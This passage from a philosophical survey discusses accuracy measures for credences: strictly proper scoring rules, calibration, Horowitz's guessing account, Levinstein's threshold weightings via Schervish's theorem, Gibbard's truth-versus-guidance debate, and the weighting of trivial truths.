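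Leitgeb and Pettigrew raised the more general objection, which Norton endorses, of why a measure should have to protect probabilistic credences and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a mischievous god who convinces someone that a non-probabilistic set of credences is the only rational response to her evidence. If those credences were 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, reasoning like Joyce's would protect them too. Excluding them because they are not probabilistic would assume the conclusion.

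One can answer that knowing a coin's bias is a good reason for a credence, whereas being deceived by a god is not. This seems right, but it relies on a prior judgment about which credences are rational, and the accuracy argument was supposed to explain such judgments. Joyce's premise could still help to extend these judgments from coins and dice to other subjects, but it doesn't derive them from closeness to the truth.

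### Proportions of truths

Robert Williams and Pettigrew use a condition suggested by Frank Ramsey. Ramsey said that if someone thinks in the same way about every yellow toadstool, her credence that a given one is unwholesome is best when it equals the proportion that are unwholesome. Williams and Pettigrew's calibration test applies this to any list of propositions. It requires that if a person must have the same credence in all of them, she is most accurate when that credence equals the proportion that are true. If two out of three are true, the best credence is 2/3.

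The test leads directly to strict propriety. Suppose k out of n propositions are true, and a credence of x costs t(x) for a truth and f(x) for a falsehood. The average penalty is

(k/n)t(x) + (1 − k/n)f(x).

This is also the penalty that someone with a credence of k/n in a single proposition expects x to receive. The calibration test requires the formula to have its minimum only at x = k/n, which is what strict propriety requires for that credence. Since k/n can be any fraction from 0 to 1, this covers every rational credence and leaves only the irrational ones. Williams and Pettigrew prove that, among continuous measures that are additive (they add up the scores of individual credences), exactly the strictly proper ones pass their test.

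Brier built his score with the same idea in mind. Norton explains that Brier wanted a forecaster who always gives the same probability of rain to do best by giving the actual frequency of rain. Brier and a colleague, Roger Allen, had noticed that forecasters responded to how they were judged. For example, a forecaster who must name a single temperature does best to name the most probable one if she earns credit only for exact hits, the median if she is judged by her average absolute error, and the mean if she is judged by her root-mean-square error.

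The calibration test requires a credence to match the proportion of truths, so it assumes that the right target is the mean of the truth values. In the urn example, the truth values are 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1/3, but their median and most common value are both 0. Matching the mean is a sensible aim for an estimate, but a person who preferred the median could also say that she wanted to be as close as possible to all three values.

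Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object to Pettigrew's earlier argument that calibration is a goal distinct from accuracy. In their example, one of two toadstools is wholesome. Bonnie has a credence of 0.5 that each is wholesome, while Clyde has a credence of 0.9 for the wholesome one and 0.2 for the other. Bonnie is perfectly calibrated across the two toadstools, but Clyde is more accurate. The newer test avoids this conflict because it compares only credences that are the same for every proposition, so it doesn't rank Bonnie above Clyde. Still, someone who cares only about accuracy might ask why she should want the test to hold.

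Norton also questions additivity. Five penalties of 0.1 have the same sum as four of 0.01 and one of 0.46. Treating the two cases as equally inaccurate requires a view about how bad it is to concentrate error in one place. Dominance arguments no longer need to assume additivity. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss 2021) reports that Pettigrew's proof without additivity had flaws, and that Michael Nielsen and Pruss then found correct proofs. The paper also replaces continuity with a weaker condition. These results reduce what a defender must assume about a strictly proper rule, but they don't explain why the rule should be strictly proper.

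### Whether a veritist needs strict propriety

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard think that veritism gives no reason to insist on strict propriety. They describe a "liberal" rule with an exponent of 3/2 and a "conservative" one with an exponent of 3. Both always give a better score to a credence closer to the truth. If someone knows that the chance of rain is 0.7, she expects a credence of about 0.84 to do best on the liberal rule and about 0.60 to do best on the conservative one. They compare the choice of rule to marking exams, where a teacher who wants accurate answers can still choose whether to deduct marks for wrong ones, and may do so when training doctors to discourage guessing. They suggest that attitudes to risk could justify different rules for credences in the same way. If only strictly proper rules are legitimate, they argue, then something other than accuracy must have epistemic value.

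The usual reply is that rational credences should be immodest, which means that anyone who holds them should expect no other credences to be more accurate. David Lewis compared this to a magazine that reviews consumer magazines, which readers have no reason to trust if it recommends a rival. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer that self-trust and coherence are goals beyond accuracy, and that a veritist may value them only as means to accuracy.

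A veritist can give this reply without treating self-trust as a goal. She hopes to explain in terms of accuracy why people should match their credences to known chances. Under the conservative rule, someone who knows that the chance is 0.7 maximizes her expected accuracy by having a credence of 0.60. The veritist's explanation would then fail, so she has a reason to reject the rule. But this is a reason to choose a measure for what it explains, and it does not follow from the idea of accuracy alone.

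Blackwell and Drucker accept that people should be immodest but deny that this requires a proper rule. Under a proper rule, a person with probabilistic credences never expects other credences to do better than her own, though she may expect them to do equally well. Blackwell and Drucker think a scoring rule describes how much a person values truth and dislikes error. If her credences and values together make her modest, she can change either. For example, someone who measures inaccuracy by plain distance is immodest about any proposition in which her credence is 0 or 1.

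They also argue that propriety leads to bad advice for someone who has made a mistake. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in rain. Dark clouds should raise it to 2/3, but she carelessly raises it to 0.8, then notices the mistake. It seems rational for her to switch to 2/3, but calculated from her credence of 0.8, the expected Brier score of 2/3 is 0.178, which is worse than the 0.160 for staying at 0.8. One could answer that discovering the mistake gives her new evidence, and that updating on it would bring her to 2/3. Blackwell and Drucker reply that she may never have considered what to believe if she discovered this kind of mistake.

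The example is a problem for the advice to maximise expected accuracy from whatever credences one has, but it gives little support to improper rules, because an expected score depends on a person's credence and not on how she arrived at it. If the careless woman would expect a better score by moving from 0.8 to 2/3, so would someone who had reached 0.8 by perfect reasoning.

### Leaving the rule open

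Some of the conditions considered so far allow only the Brier score, while others allow a whole family of rules. If several rules are allowed, Bronfman's objection applies, because the recommended replacements for the same defective credences may differ from rule to rule. The theorem in Pruss implies that on each suitable rule, some probabilistic credences dominate Phil's 0.9 and 0.2, but not that the same ones do so on every rule.

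The difficulty doesn't arise in every case. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and her credences are scored by a strictly proper rule that treats both propositions alike. If she had the same credence x in each, her total penalty would be t(x) + f(x), whether or not it rained. This is twice the penalty that someone with a credence of 0.5 expects x to receive, so it is lowest at 0.5. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would therefore be better under every such rule. Phil's credences lack this symmetry, so the credences that improve on his can differ from rule to rule.

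Pettigrew avoids the objection by adding a symmetry condition that leaves only the Brier score. The economist Reinhard Selten defended a similar condition in 1998. He thought that if one of two theories is right and we don't know which, it is only fair to count the wrong one as equally far from the truth in either case. Suppose one theory gives rain a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. On the Brier score, believing the wrong theory adds 0.16 to the expected penalty whichever is right. On the log score, believing 0.9 when 0.5 is right adds about 0.51, and believing 0.5 when 0.9 is right adds about 0.37.

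Norton finds Selten's condition appealing but unjustified. The distance between two towns is the same in both directions because neither town has a special role. In Selten's comparison, one of the probabilities is correct and the other is a forecast, so it isn't obviously symmetrical. A forecaster might reasonably think it worse to be overconfident than too cautious. The conditions strong enough to answer Bronfman are therefore harder to defend as part of what "accuracy" means.

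### Accuracy as true guesses

Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, tries to explain accuracy without starting from a numerical distance. In her view, the accuracy of a person's credences depends on whether the guesses they license are true. To guess, in her sense, is to choose between two propositions with the sole aim of choosing a true one. A person's credences license choosing whichever proposition the person thinks more likely, or either one if they seem equally likely. Only choices between a true proposition and a false one count towards accuracy, since otherwise either guess would do equally well.

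Joyce rejected guessing as a model for credences because a near miss is as wrong as a wild one. Horowitz answers that closeness matters once we consider many questions. Suppose it rains, and Tim and Jim had credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in rain. Both would have guessed correctly if asked whether it would rain. But suppose they also had a credence of 0.7 that one of the first seven tickets would win a ten-ticket lottery. If they had to guess either that or rain, Tim would have picked rain and Jim the lottery. If the eighth ticket wins, only Tim's guess is true.

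This doesn't quite show that credences closer to the truth are always more accurate. Horowitz imagines someone who, by luck, is more confident of every truth than of any falsehood, even though many of his credences are far from 0 and 1. He would answer every question that counts as well as an omniscient person would. Horowitz explains why the omniscient person is still more accurate by considering each credence separately from the person who has it. A credence of 0.8 in a truth licenses a true guess against any false rival with a credence below 0.8, while a credence of 0.6 does so only against rivals below 0.6.

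Horowitz's account also supports a kind of immodesty. Suppose a person must decide in advance which credences to use in an exam with one forced choice, without knowing its topic. They should use their own, because credences that ranked two propositions differently might lead them to choose the one they think less likely. To show that their credences are also better than all others that give the same ranking, Horowitz has to assume that the person has opinions about a very rich set of propositions, such as propositions about a factory that might produce coins of every possible bias.

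Horowitz prefers not to combine guesses into a score, but she describes preliminary work by the philosopher Gabrielle Kerbel that does so. In Kerbel's game, a player chooses between a proposition and the claim that a biased coin will land heads. The player knows the coin's bias, matches her credence in heads to it, and gets a point if her choice is true. Horowitz reports that Kerbel can extend the game to a strictly proper scoring rule.

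If every bias is equally common, the score is easy to calculate. Let x be the player's credence in the proposition and c the coin's chance of landing heads. She chooses the proposition when c is below x and heads when c is above x. If the proposition is true, she earns a certain point from all the coins with c below x, which are a fraction x of the total. From the rest she earns c on average, and adding these up from x to 1 gives (1 − x²)/2. Her expected number of points is therefore

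x + (1 − x²)/2 = 1 − (1 − x)²/2.

If the proposition is false, she earns points only from the coins with c above x, so she expects (1 − x²)/2 points. In both cases, her expected points equal a constant minus half her Brier score. The constant is 1 if the proposition is true and 1/2 if it is false. It doesn't depend on her credence, so it can't affect which credence she expects to do best.

The constants disappear if we follow Horowitz and count only questions with one true and one false option. When the proposition is true, the player makes an avoidable mistake if she chooses heads and the coin lands tails. The probability of this is 1 − c for each coin with c above x, which averages (1 − x)²/2 over all the coins. When the proposition is false, she makes an avoidable mistake if she chooses the proposition and the coin lands heads, which averages x²/2. Her rate of avoidable mistakes is therefore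 half her Brier score. With a credence of 0.7 in rain, the rate is 4.5% if it rains and 24.5% if it doesn't.

This partly answers Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's complaint that nobody has said how to measure accuracy. Differences between Brier scores now represent differences in how often a person would guess wrongly, and we can explain this in terms of truth and falsehood alone. But the answer depends on two assumptions about the rival propositions.

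The game assumes that a rival proposition in which the player has a credence of 0.7 is true 70% of the time. Horowitz also considers a player whose credence in the rival is unrelated to its truth. The rival always has the opposite truth value to the original proposition, and the player's credence in it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If her credence in the original proposition is x, her chance of a false guess is 1 − x when that proposition is true and x when it is false, which is simply the distance between her credence and the truth. A player with a credence of 0.8 then expects to guess correctly more often by adopting a higher one: 68% of the time with 0.8, 74% with 0.9, and 80% with 1. Kerbel's game avoids this result because its rivals have known chances and the player matches her credences to them. As in Joyce's argument from chances, the case for strict propriety starts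 from credences that are already well founded.

The other assumption is that every bias is equally common. One might defend it by saying that we have no reason to favour some biases over others. But we could describe the same coins by their odds, and spread them evenly on a scale where going from 1 to 1 to 10 to 1 is as big a step as going from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. There would then be many more coins that almost always land the same way. Weighting each coin by 1/(c(1 − c)), as this scale requires, turns the total for avoidable mistakes into −ln x for a truth and −ln(1 − x) for a falsehood, which is the log score. (The weights add up to infinity, so this total is no longer a rate.)

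An even spread of chances thus leads to the Brier score, and an even spread on the scale of odds leads to the log score. The truth about rain gives no reason to prefer either. A person could weight the rivals by how often she expects to compare them with rain, but the measure would then depend on which questions she expects to face, and perhaps on why she needs to answer them.

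## Scoring rules as averages over practical decisions

Someone who forecasts rain will probably use the forecast to make a choice, such as whether to carry an umbrella, cancel a picnic or bet with a friend. Each choice has its own decision threshold, the credence above which acting is better than not acting. A 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish shows how to build scoring rules from such choices, and Levinstein uses it to explain what makes one credence better than another. The mathematics is much the same as in Kerbel's coin game, with decision thresholds in place of the coins' biases and practical losses in place of false guesses.

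### One decision

Levinstein's example is Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her utilities are as follows.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| No umbrella | −4 | 0 |

If her credence in rain is x, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −x − 2(1 − x) = x − 2, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of −4x. She should take it if x is above 2/5.

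She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so Levinstein subtracts 1 from both losses in the rain column. The loss is then 3 for going without an umbrella in the rain, 2 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 for the right choice. The threshold is 2/(2 + 3), the loss from wrongly acting divided by the sum of the two losses, just as it was for all-or-nothing belief. The sum, 5, represents the stakes, and dividing by it gives losses of 3/5 and 2/5. In any decision with a threshold of q and stakes of 1, the loss is 1 − q for failing to act if the proposition is true, and q for acting if it is false.

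We can now score Alice's credence by the loss it leads to. If it rains, a credence of 2/5 or less gets a penalty of 3/5 and a higher one gets none. If it stays dry, a credence above 2/5 gets a penalty of 2/5 and any other gets none. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.3 × 2/5 = 0.12 for any credence above 2/5 and 0.7 × 3/5 = 0.42 for any other. The rule is proper, so she expects no credence to do better than 0.7, but it is not strictly proper, because she expects 0.41 and 1 to do equally well.

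### Many decisions

Alice may not know which decision she will face. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of a decision with a threshold of 1/2 and stakes of 1, and a 50% chance of one with a threshold of 2/3 and stakes of 15. Multiplying probability by stakes gives the two decisions weights of 0.5 and 7.5. Her expected losses are then as follows.

| Credence in rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
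|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Above 1/2 and up to 2/3 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 5.25 |

It matters much more which side of 2/3 her credence is on than which side of 1/2.

Each additional threshold adds a step to the penalties. A choice among three actions can also have two thresholds. Alice might, for example, go out without protection at low credences, take an umbrella at middling ones and stay at home at high ones. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, state the general result that every decision under uncertainty generates a proper scoring rule. The penalty for a forecast is the loss someone suffers by choosing the action that would be best if the forecast were correct.

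If the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the steps merge into a smooth curve. Let m(q) be the probability density of facing a decision with a threshold of q, multiplied by the expected stakes of such a decision. This is the threshold weighting, which Levinstein calls the support function. If the proposition is true, Alice wrongly fails to act whenever the threshold is at or above her credence x. Her penalty is

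∫ₓ¹ (1 − q)m(q) dq.

If the proposition is false, she wrongly acts whenever the threshold is below x, and her penalty is

∫₀ˣ q·m(q) dq.

By Schervish's theorem, these two penalties always form a proper scoring rule, which is strictly proper if m is positive almost everywhere. With some generalisation, the method yields every proper scoring rule apart from a few uninteresting ones.

To see why such rules are proper, suppose Alice has a credence of 0.7 but acts as if it were 0.8. For thresholds below 0.7 or above 0.8, she does what she would have done anyway. For a threshold q in between, she acts when her own credence recommends not acting, and this raises her expected loss by q − 0.7 times the stakes. More generally, if she has a credence of p and acts on a higher credence y, her expected loss rises by

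∫ₚʸ (q − p)m(q) dq.

The integral is positive as long as some of the weight lies between p and y, and the same reasoning applies if y is lower than p. If m is always 2, the integral is (y − p)², which is how much worse she expects y to do than p on the Brier score.

No weighting of thresholds gives plain distance. Plain distance would suit someone who answers the question "Will it rain?" at random, saying yes with a probability equal to her credence. If her credence is 0.7, she has a 30% chance of being wrong if it rains and a 70% chance if it doesn't. She would do better by always saying yes, which is why she expects a credence of 1 to score better than her own on this measure. People who maximise expected utility don't choose at random like this, so they have a reason to reject plain distance that doesn't depend on intuitions about closeness.

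### The weighting behind each score

With m(q) = 2, the two integrals are (1 − x)² and x², the penalties of the Brier score. Levinstein illustrates the Brier score with a ticket that pays $2 if a proposition is true, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. Suppose the proposition is that it will rain, and someone has a credence of 0.7 in it. She will buy the ticket if it costs less than $1.40. If it rains, there is a 30% chance that she turned the ticket down, missing an average profit of 30 cents, so her expected loss is 9 cents. If it stays dry, there is a 70% chance that she bought the ticket, at an average price of 70 cents, so her expected loss is 49 cents. These losses, in dollars, equal her Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.49.

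The log score comes from m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), the same weighting as for Kerbel's coins, because the functions inside the two integrals are then 1/q and 1/(1 − q). The spherical score, the rule that Pettigrew compared with the log score in the case of Phil, comes from

m(q) = 1/(q² + (1 − q)²)^(3/2).

This weighting is highest at 0.5, where it is about 2.8 times its value at 0 or 1. The next table compares the weight each score gives to several ranges of thresholds, scaled so that each score's weight between 0.50 and 0.51 is 1.

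| Thresholds | Brier score | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 to 0.81 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 to 0.91 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 1 | 17.6 | 0.37 |

A person who uses the log score, which is the usual objective for training language models, therefore gives thresholds between 0.98 and 0.99 about 18 times as much weight as those between 0.50 and 0.51. The total weight on thresholds between 0.99 and 1 is infinite. If the amount anyone can win or lose is limited, no expectations about future decisions could produce this weighting exactly. Foster and Hart exclude the log score from their results because its penalties have no upper limit.

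The same person may need different scoring rules for different propositions. Levinstein considers the chance that his house will burn down in the next year. Whether his credence is 0.01 or 0.0001 makes a large difference to what he would pay for insurance, so the log score fits this part of the scale. But it gives almost as much weight to thresholds between one in ten million and one in a million as to those between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, even though one in ten million and one in a million are practically the same for him. For rain, he thinks the spherical score is a good approximation, since his decisions about umbrellas, picnics and baseball tickets depend on whether his credence is above or below about 0.5.

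The weighting need not be symmetrical either. For example, m(q) = 3q gives the strictly proper rule with a cubic penalty for falsehoods. This rule suits a person who expects high-threshold decisions to matter most. In those decisions, acting wrongly is much worse than wrongly failing to act. The rule therefore has a simple practical meaning, even though its penalty for truths, 1/2 − 3x²/2 + x³, looks arbitrary as a measure of distance.

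Someone with no idea what decisions she will face might want to weight them all equally, but whether a weighting is equal depends on the scale, as with the biases of Kerbel's coins. Levinstein calls the Brier score the most egalitarian rule because it gives every threshold the same weight. It is uniform over probabilities, while the log score is uniform over log-odds, the logarithm of q/(1 − q), where q is the threshold. This ratio is the loss from acting wrongly divided by the loss from wrongly failing to act. The Brier score gives decisions with a ratio between 1 and 10 about five times as much weight as those with a ratio between 10 and 100, while the log score gives both groups the same weight.

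"Equal stakes" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose one decision has a threshold of 0.5 and another has a threshold of 0.99. Equal stakes could mean that the two possible mistakes cost $100 in total in each decision. It could also mean that the cheaper mistake costs $1 in each, but then the totals are $2 and $100, so the second decision counts 50 times as much. Ignorance about future decisions therefore doesn't determine a single scoring rule.

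### Choosing what to find out

The threshold weighting can affect which evidence Alice should collect, though not which credence she should have given her present evidence. In another of Levinstein's examples, she has a credence of 0.5 that her favourite team will win. She can check a website to see who is pitching, which will change her credence to either 0.75 or 0.25. Or she can use a source with a 20% chance of revealing the result and an 80% chance of telling her nothing. Her expected Brier score is 0.1875 with the website and 0.2 with the other source, so she should choose the website. Her expected log scores are about 0.56 and 0.55, so under the log rule she should choose the other source.

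This is because the two sources help with different decisions. The website can change what she does only if her threshold is between 0.25 and 0.75. If she needs a credence of 0.9 before she will act, she won't act no matter who is pitching. The other source has some chance of helping at every threshold. For a decision with a threshold of 0.5 and stakes of 1, the website reduces her expected loss by 0.125 and the other source by 0.05. With a threshold of 0.9, the reductions are 0 and 0.01. The website is better for thresholds between about 0.31 and 0.69, and the other source is better for the rest, which carry much of the log score's weight.

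Some sources are better whatever the weighting. Levinstein compares a poll of 5,000 voters with a poll of 50, both conducted by reasonable methods. Alice should prefer the larger poll whatever she plans to do with the result. In another of his examples, Alice would adopt either Bob's or Carol's credence if she heard it. She knows that Bob's will be 0.6 or 0.4 and that Carol's will be 0.8 or 0.2, so she expects Carol to be more accurate on every strictly proper scoring rule.

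Someone could keep epistemic value separate from practical priorities by relying only on comparisons that hold on every weighting, but she would have to give up the measurability claim. She could say that a higher credence in a truth is more accurate than a lower one, and that the larger poll is more informative. But she couldn't rank the website against the other source, or say how much better the larger poll is.

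Foster and Hart identify another part of a forecaster's performance that doesn't depend on the weighting. Any proper score for a series of forecasts is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is zero if it rains on exactly 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and the same holds for every other forecast probability. The refinement score measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, and is zero if every group of days with the same forecast is all wet or all dry.

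Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster's calibration score on the Brier rule approaches zero, it also approaches zero on every bounded proper rule. The practical equivalent of this score is regret, meaning how much a user could have gained by consistently responding differently to some of the forecasts. A user of well-calibrated forecasts has no such regret in the long run, whatever her goals, provided her gains and losses are bounded. Comparisons of refinement, however, can depend on the scoring rule. They construct two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts in which the second does at least as well as the first on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score.

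Calibration alone doesn't tell us much about how well someone forecasts. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated. To compare two calibrated forecasters who separate the days differently, we may need to decide which decision thresholds matter.

### Gibbard on truth and guidance

Levinstein's account explains why a person who uses her credences to make decisions would expect them to do best. In "Rational Credence and the Value of Truth", part of a symposium in *Oxford studies in epistemology. Volume 2*, Gibbard had argued that a concern for truth alone doesn't explain this.

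Someone who cares only about the truth of a proposition wants her credence in it to be higher if it is true and lower if it is false. Absolute distance from the truth value fits this preference as well as the Brier score does, so caring about truth doesn't guarantee that she will endorse her own credences. If she values her credences as guides to action, and any probability threshold for acting might turn out to matter, she will endorse them, by Schervish's theorem.

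The symposium includes Frank Arntzenius's "Rationality and Self-Confidence", Eric Swanson's note on Gibbard's paper, and Gibbard's reply to both, "Aiming at Truth Over Time". Time matters because credences also guide later credences, as in Horowitz's case, taken from Arntzenius, of someone who jumps to a conclusion too early.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain next month, and measures inaccuracy by the distance between her credence and the truth value (1 if it rains, 0 if it doesn't). Tomorrow she will see a forecast, which she thinks has a 60% chance of supporting a credence of 0.9 and a 40% chance of supporting 0.4. If she adopts a credence of 1 today, her expected inaccuracy falls from 0.42 to 0.30. But if she then updates by conditionalization, no forecast can change her mind, so her expected inaccuracy stays at 0.30. If she waits for the forecast before jumping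 to 1 or 0, she expects an inaccuracy of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22 from tomorrow on. Compared with waiting, jumping today therefore lowers her expected inaccuracy by 0.12 today but raises it by 0.08 on each later day. If she cares about her accuracy on at least two later days as much as she cares about it today, she should wait.

So a person can have a reason to keep her credence even if she cares only about truth. This blurs the contrast between truth and guidance, because her credence guides her later beliefs rather than whether she carries an umbrella. But plain distance is still not strictly proper. She expects a credence of 1 to be more accurate today, and she will move to a credence of 0 or 1 once she expects no more evidence.

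Gibbard therefore seems right that wanting the truth isn't enough to justify strict propriety, but the missing reason need not be practical. Williams and Pettigrew's calibration test leads to strict propriety without involving decisions. Kerbel's coin game also leads to it, and her player only wants to guess correctly. Credences do serve as guides in her game, but they guide the choice between two propositions.

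### Whether the measure is practical

Levinstein accepts that someone may yet find a purely epistemic justification for proper scoring rules. His own account starts from practical decisions, and he expects it to appeal to functionalists, who think beliefs make sense only through how they combine with desires to produce action. He still regards his scores as epistemic in a derivative sense, because they don't refer to any particular decision.

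But this "quasi-separable" value still varies with the decisions a person expects. The suspicious husband may have to decide whether to confront his wife or see a lawyer, while the stranger on the train expects no such decision. If both have a credence of 0.8 that she is having an affair, their penalties can differ. If the stranger were certain that he would never have to act on the matter, his threshold weighting would be zero everywhere, so every credence would get the same penalty.

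Levinstein gets strict propriety by assuming that a person leaves open the possibility, however remote, of facing a decision with any threshold. The stranger's wild guess about the affair would then be slightly worse than a careful judgment, but only because he might one day have to act on it. This seems an implausible explanation of why the guess is worse. Defenders of separation can say instead that the guess is worse because it is likely to be further from the truth.

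It is also unclear which proposition a decision depends on. Suppose Alice would take an umbrella in heavy rain but not in light rain. Her choice is a bet on rain if she considers only rain and no rain, but a bet on heavy rain if she distinguishes the two kinds. The score for her credence in rain therefore depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. Levinstein has no general solution, though he leans towards using the finest division she can manage.

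The practical account does have an answer to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's complaint about measurement. Penalties are expected losses of utility, so they are as meaningful as utilities, which we can measure through choices between lotteries. To get this result, Levinstein assumes that the person maximises expected utility and has credences that obey the laws of probability. He relies on the betting argument for the assumption about credences, so his scores can't provide the independent argument for probabilism that Joyce wanted. He also assumes that a single probability function represents the person's beliefs, and leaves open what happens without that idealisation.

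Defenders of separation can accept the theorem and reject the practical interpretation. The theorem doesn't contradict veritism, which Pettigrew (2015) presents as the starting point of the accuracy argument for probabilism. A floor's area determines how many tiles will cover it, but the floor would have that area even if no one tiled it. Similarly, the Brier score can equal the average loss of someone who buys tickets at random prices without getting its value from those losses. The integrals are also the same whether q is a decision threshold or the bias of one of Kerbel's coins.

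This reply protects the separation of source better than the separation of measure. Strictly proper rules that give no penalty for being certain of a truth or for having no credence in a falsehood can differ only in their threshold weightings, so anyone who chooses one of them also chooses a weighting, whatever her reasons. Someone who adopts the log score purely out of love of truth will still choose the source with a 20% chance of revealing the result over the website about the pitcher, as would someone who expected most of her decisions to have extreme thresholds.

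To keep the measure free of preferences, she needs a reason for her weighting that doesn't depend on what she expects to do or what she cares about. Some of the derivations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy single out the Brier score, which weights every threshold equally. If their conditions were part of the concept of accuracy, that concept would give her a reason for equal weighting, and the weighting's usefulness to a buyer facing random prices would be incidental. But those conditions, such as measuring distance in a straight line, are the ones critics find least justified. If accuracy requires only strict propriety, it doesn't determine which weighting she should use.

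## Which truths count, and how much

A threshold weighting determines which errors about a single proposition matter most. To score everything a person believes, we must also combine her scores for different propositions. Simply adding them up treats all propositions alike, so a truth about the number of grains of sand in the Sahara would count as much as a truth about how stars form. Few people think it should, but people disagree about whether the difference is epistemic, practical or both.

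### Trivial truths

Many epistemologists use trivial truths to argue against veritism. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, collects several versions. William Alston reports the common remark that if all we wanted was more true beliefs, we could do no better than memorise telephone directories. Michael DePaul compares two sets of true beliefs. The first is a well-established scientific theory and the evidence for it, and the second is a set of justified beliefs about simple sums and one's own passing thoughts. He expects most people to call the first set epistemically better. Since both sets contain the same number of truths, he concludes that truth isn't the only thing of epistemic value.

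Usefulness doesn't seem to explain the difference. Levinstein notes in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* (2018) that Wikipedia covers medieval heresies and quasars, which rarely help its readers make decisions, but would reject a carefully researched history of someone's front lawn. Conversely, the result of a coin toss matters a lot to someone who has bet on it, but has little epistemic importance.

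Alvin Goldman, a leading veritist, thinks that people seek information both out of curiosity, as when they wonder what killed the dinosaurs, and for practical reasons, as when they compare car prices. He and Alston hold that only truths of interest or importance have epistemic value in themselves.

Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, argues that curiosity is partly practical. Philosophers enjoy gossip about which professors are changing universities, but most would soon lose interest in similar gossip from a planet near Alpha Centauri. Grimm infers that this kind of curiosity comes from philosophers' concern for their own lives. Epistemic curiosity instead comes from puzzlement, when someone sees that things could have been different and wants to know why they are as they are. A person who notices that the tide rises and falls may wonder why, even if she never goes to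 sea.

This gives significance a source that isn't practical, but no way to measure it. What puzzles someone depends on what she already believes, so the same truth can be significant for one person and not for another. The form of a question doesn't show how significant it is either. For example, the answer to why there are 53 specks of dust on a table rather than 52 seems trivial.

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher rejects any single standard of scientific significance and thinks that significance depends on context, according to *Science and the Common Good* (2002), a review of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. Another review, Carnegie Council's *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, explains his comparison of science with maps, which reflect the interests of the societies that make them. Kitcher still holds that successful science is approximately true of a world independent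 of us. On his view, interests help determine which questions scientists ask, but they don't make the answers true. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, describes Kitcher's norm for choosing questions, "well ordered science", which appeals to the outcome of an imagined ideal deliberation. If importance weights came from such a deliberation, they would reflect people's considered interests, so a measure of epistemic value that used them would not be separate from preferences.

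Treanor thinks the argument from trivial truths fails, even without an account of significance, because it assumes that two true sentences contain the same amount of truth. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs. Someone who knows that a man has a daughter and a son knows more than someone who knows only that he has a daughter, although each can express what she knows in one sentence. Likewise, a sentence about star formation may contain more truth than one about the distance between two grains of sand, so someone who prefers the first could simply be preferring more truth.

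If more significant truths simply contained more truth, a veritist could explain significance without appealing to anyone's interests, but she would need a way to measure amounts of truth. Information theory offers one measure, by which a message carries more information the less probable it was beforehand. A random ten-digit telephone number carries about 33 bits, while the answer to whether there is life on other planets carries only one bit if yes and no were equally likely. The veritist could reply that discovering life would also settle many other questions, but she would then have to say which ones to include.

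Some philosophers keep veritism without measuring amounts of truth. Pritchard argues in *Truth as a Fundamental Value* that someone can treat truth as fundamental without valuing all truths equally. Reuben Sass argues that significance has epistemic value, but that this value derives entirely from the value of truth.

### Fixed weights

Once someone has decided how much each proposition matters, she can multiply each Brier score by an importance weight before adding them up. The total remains strictly proper as long as the weights are positive and don't depend on how things turn out. Multiplying her expected penalties for a proposition by the same positive number doesn't change which credence has the lowest expected penalty, so she still expects her own credences to do best.

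The weights do affect what she should investigate. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is even, and a credence of 0.8 in some claim about how stars form. An oracle offers to settle one of the two questions. Her expected Brier score is 0.25 for the sand and 0.16 for the stars, and the oracle would reduce the one she chooses to zero. With equal weights, she should ask about the sand. If the claim about stars has ten times the weight, she should ask about the stars, because the expected weighted improvement is then 1.6 for the stars and 0.25 for the sand.

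Giving trivial truths zero weight makes it hard to explain why careless beliefs about them are unjustified. Grimm imagines a bored patient who counts the specks of dust on a table in a doctor's waiting room and carelessly concludes that there are 53. The answer has no epistemic importance, but we would still call his belief unjustified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for any account of rational belief that counts only truths of interest or importance. With a weight of zero, every credence about the dust gets the same penalty, so the patient's carelessness doesn't affect his score. But with any positive weight, however small, he would expect the best score from the credence his evidence supports. A veritist can therefore answer most of the objection by giving trivial truths very little weight instead of none.

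Fixed weights also affect which credences improve on incoherent ones. Suppose the person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is now scored with a weight of 3 on rain and 1 on no rain. Her penalty is 0.84 if it rains and 1.24 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would reduce these to 0.81 and 1.21. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5, which dominated hers under equal weights, now have a penalty of 1 if it rains, which is worse than her 0.84. One could reply that a proposition and its negation should always have the same weight because they concern the same question, but that is a further condition on the measure.

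### When importance depends on the facts

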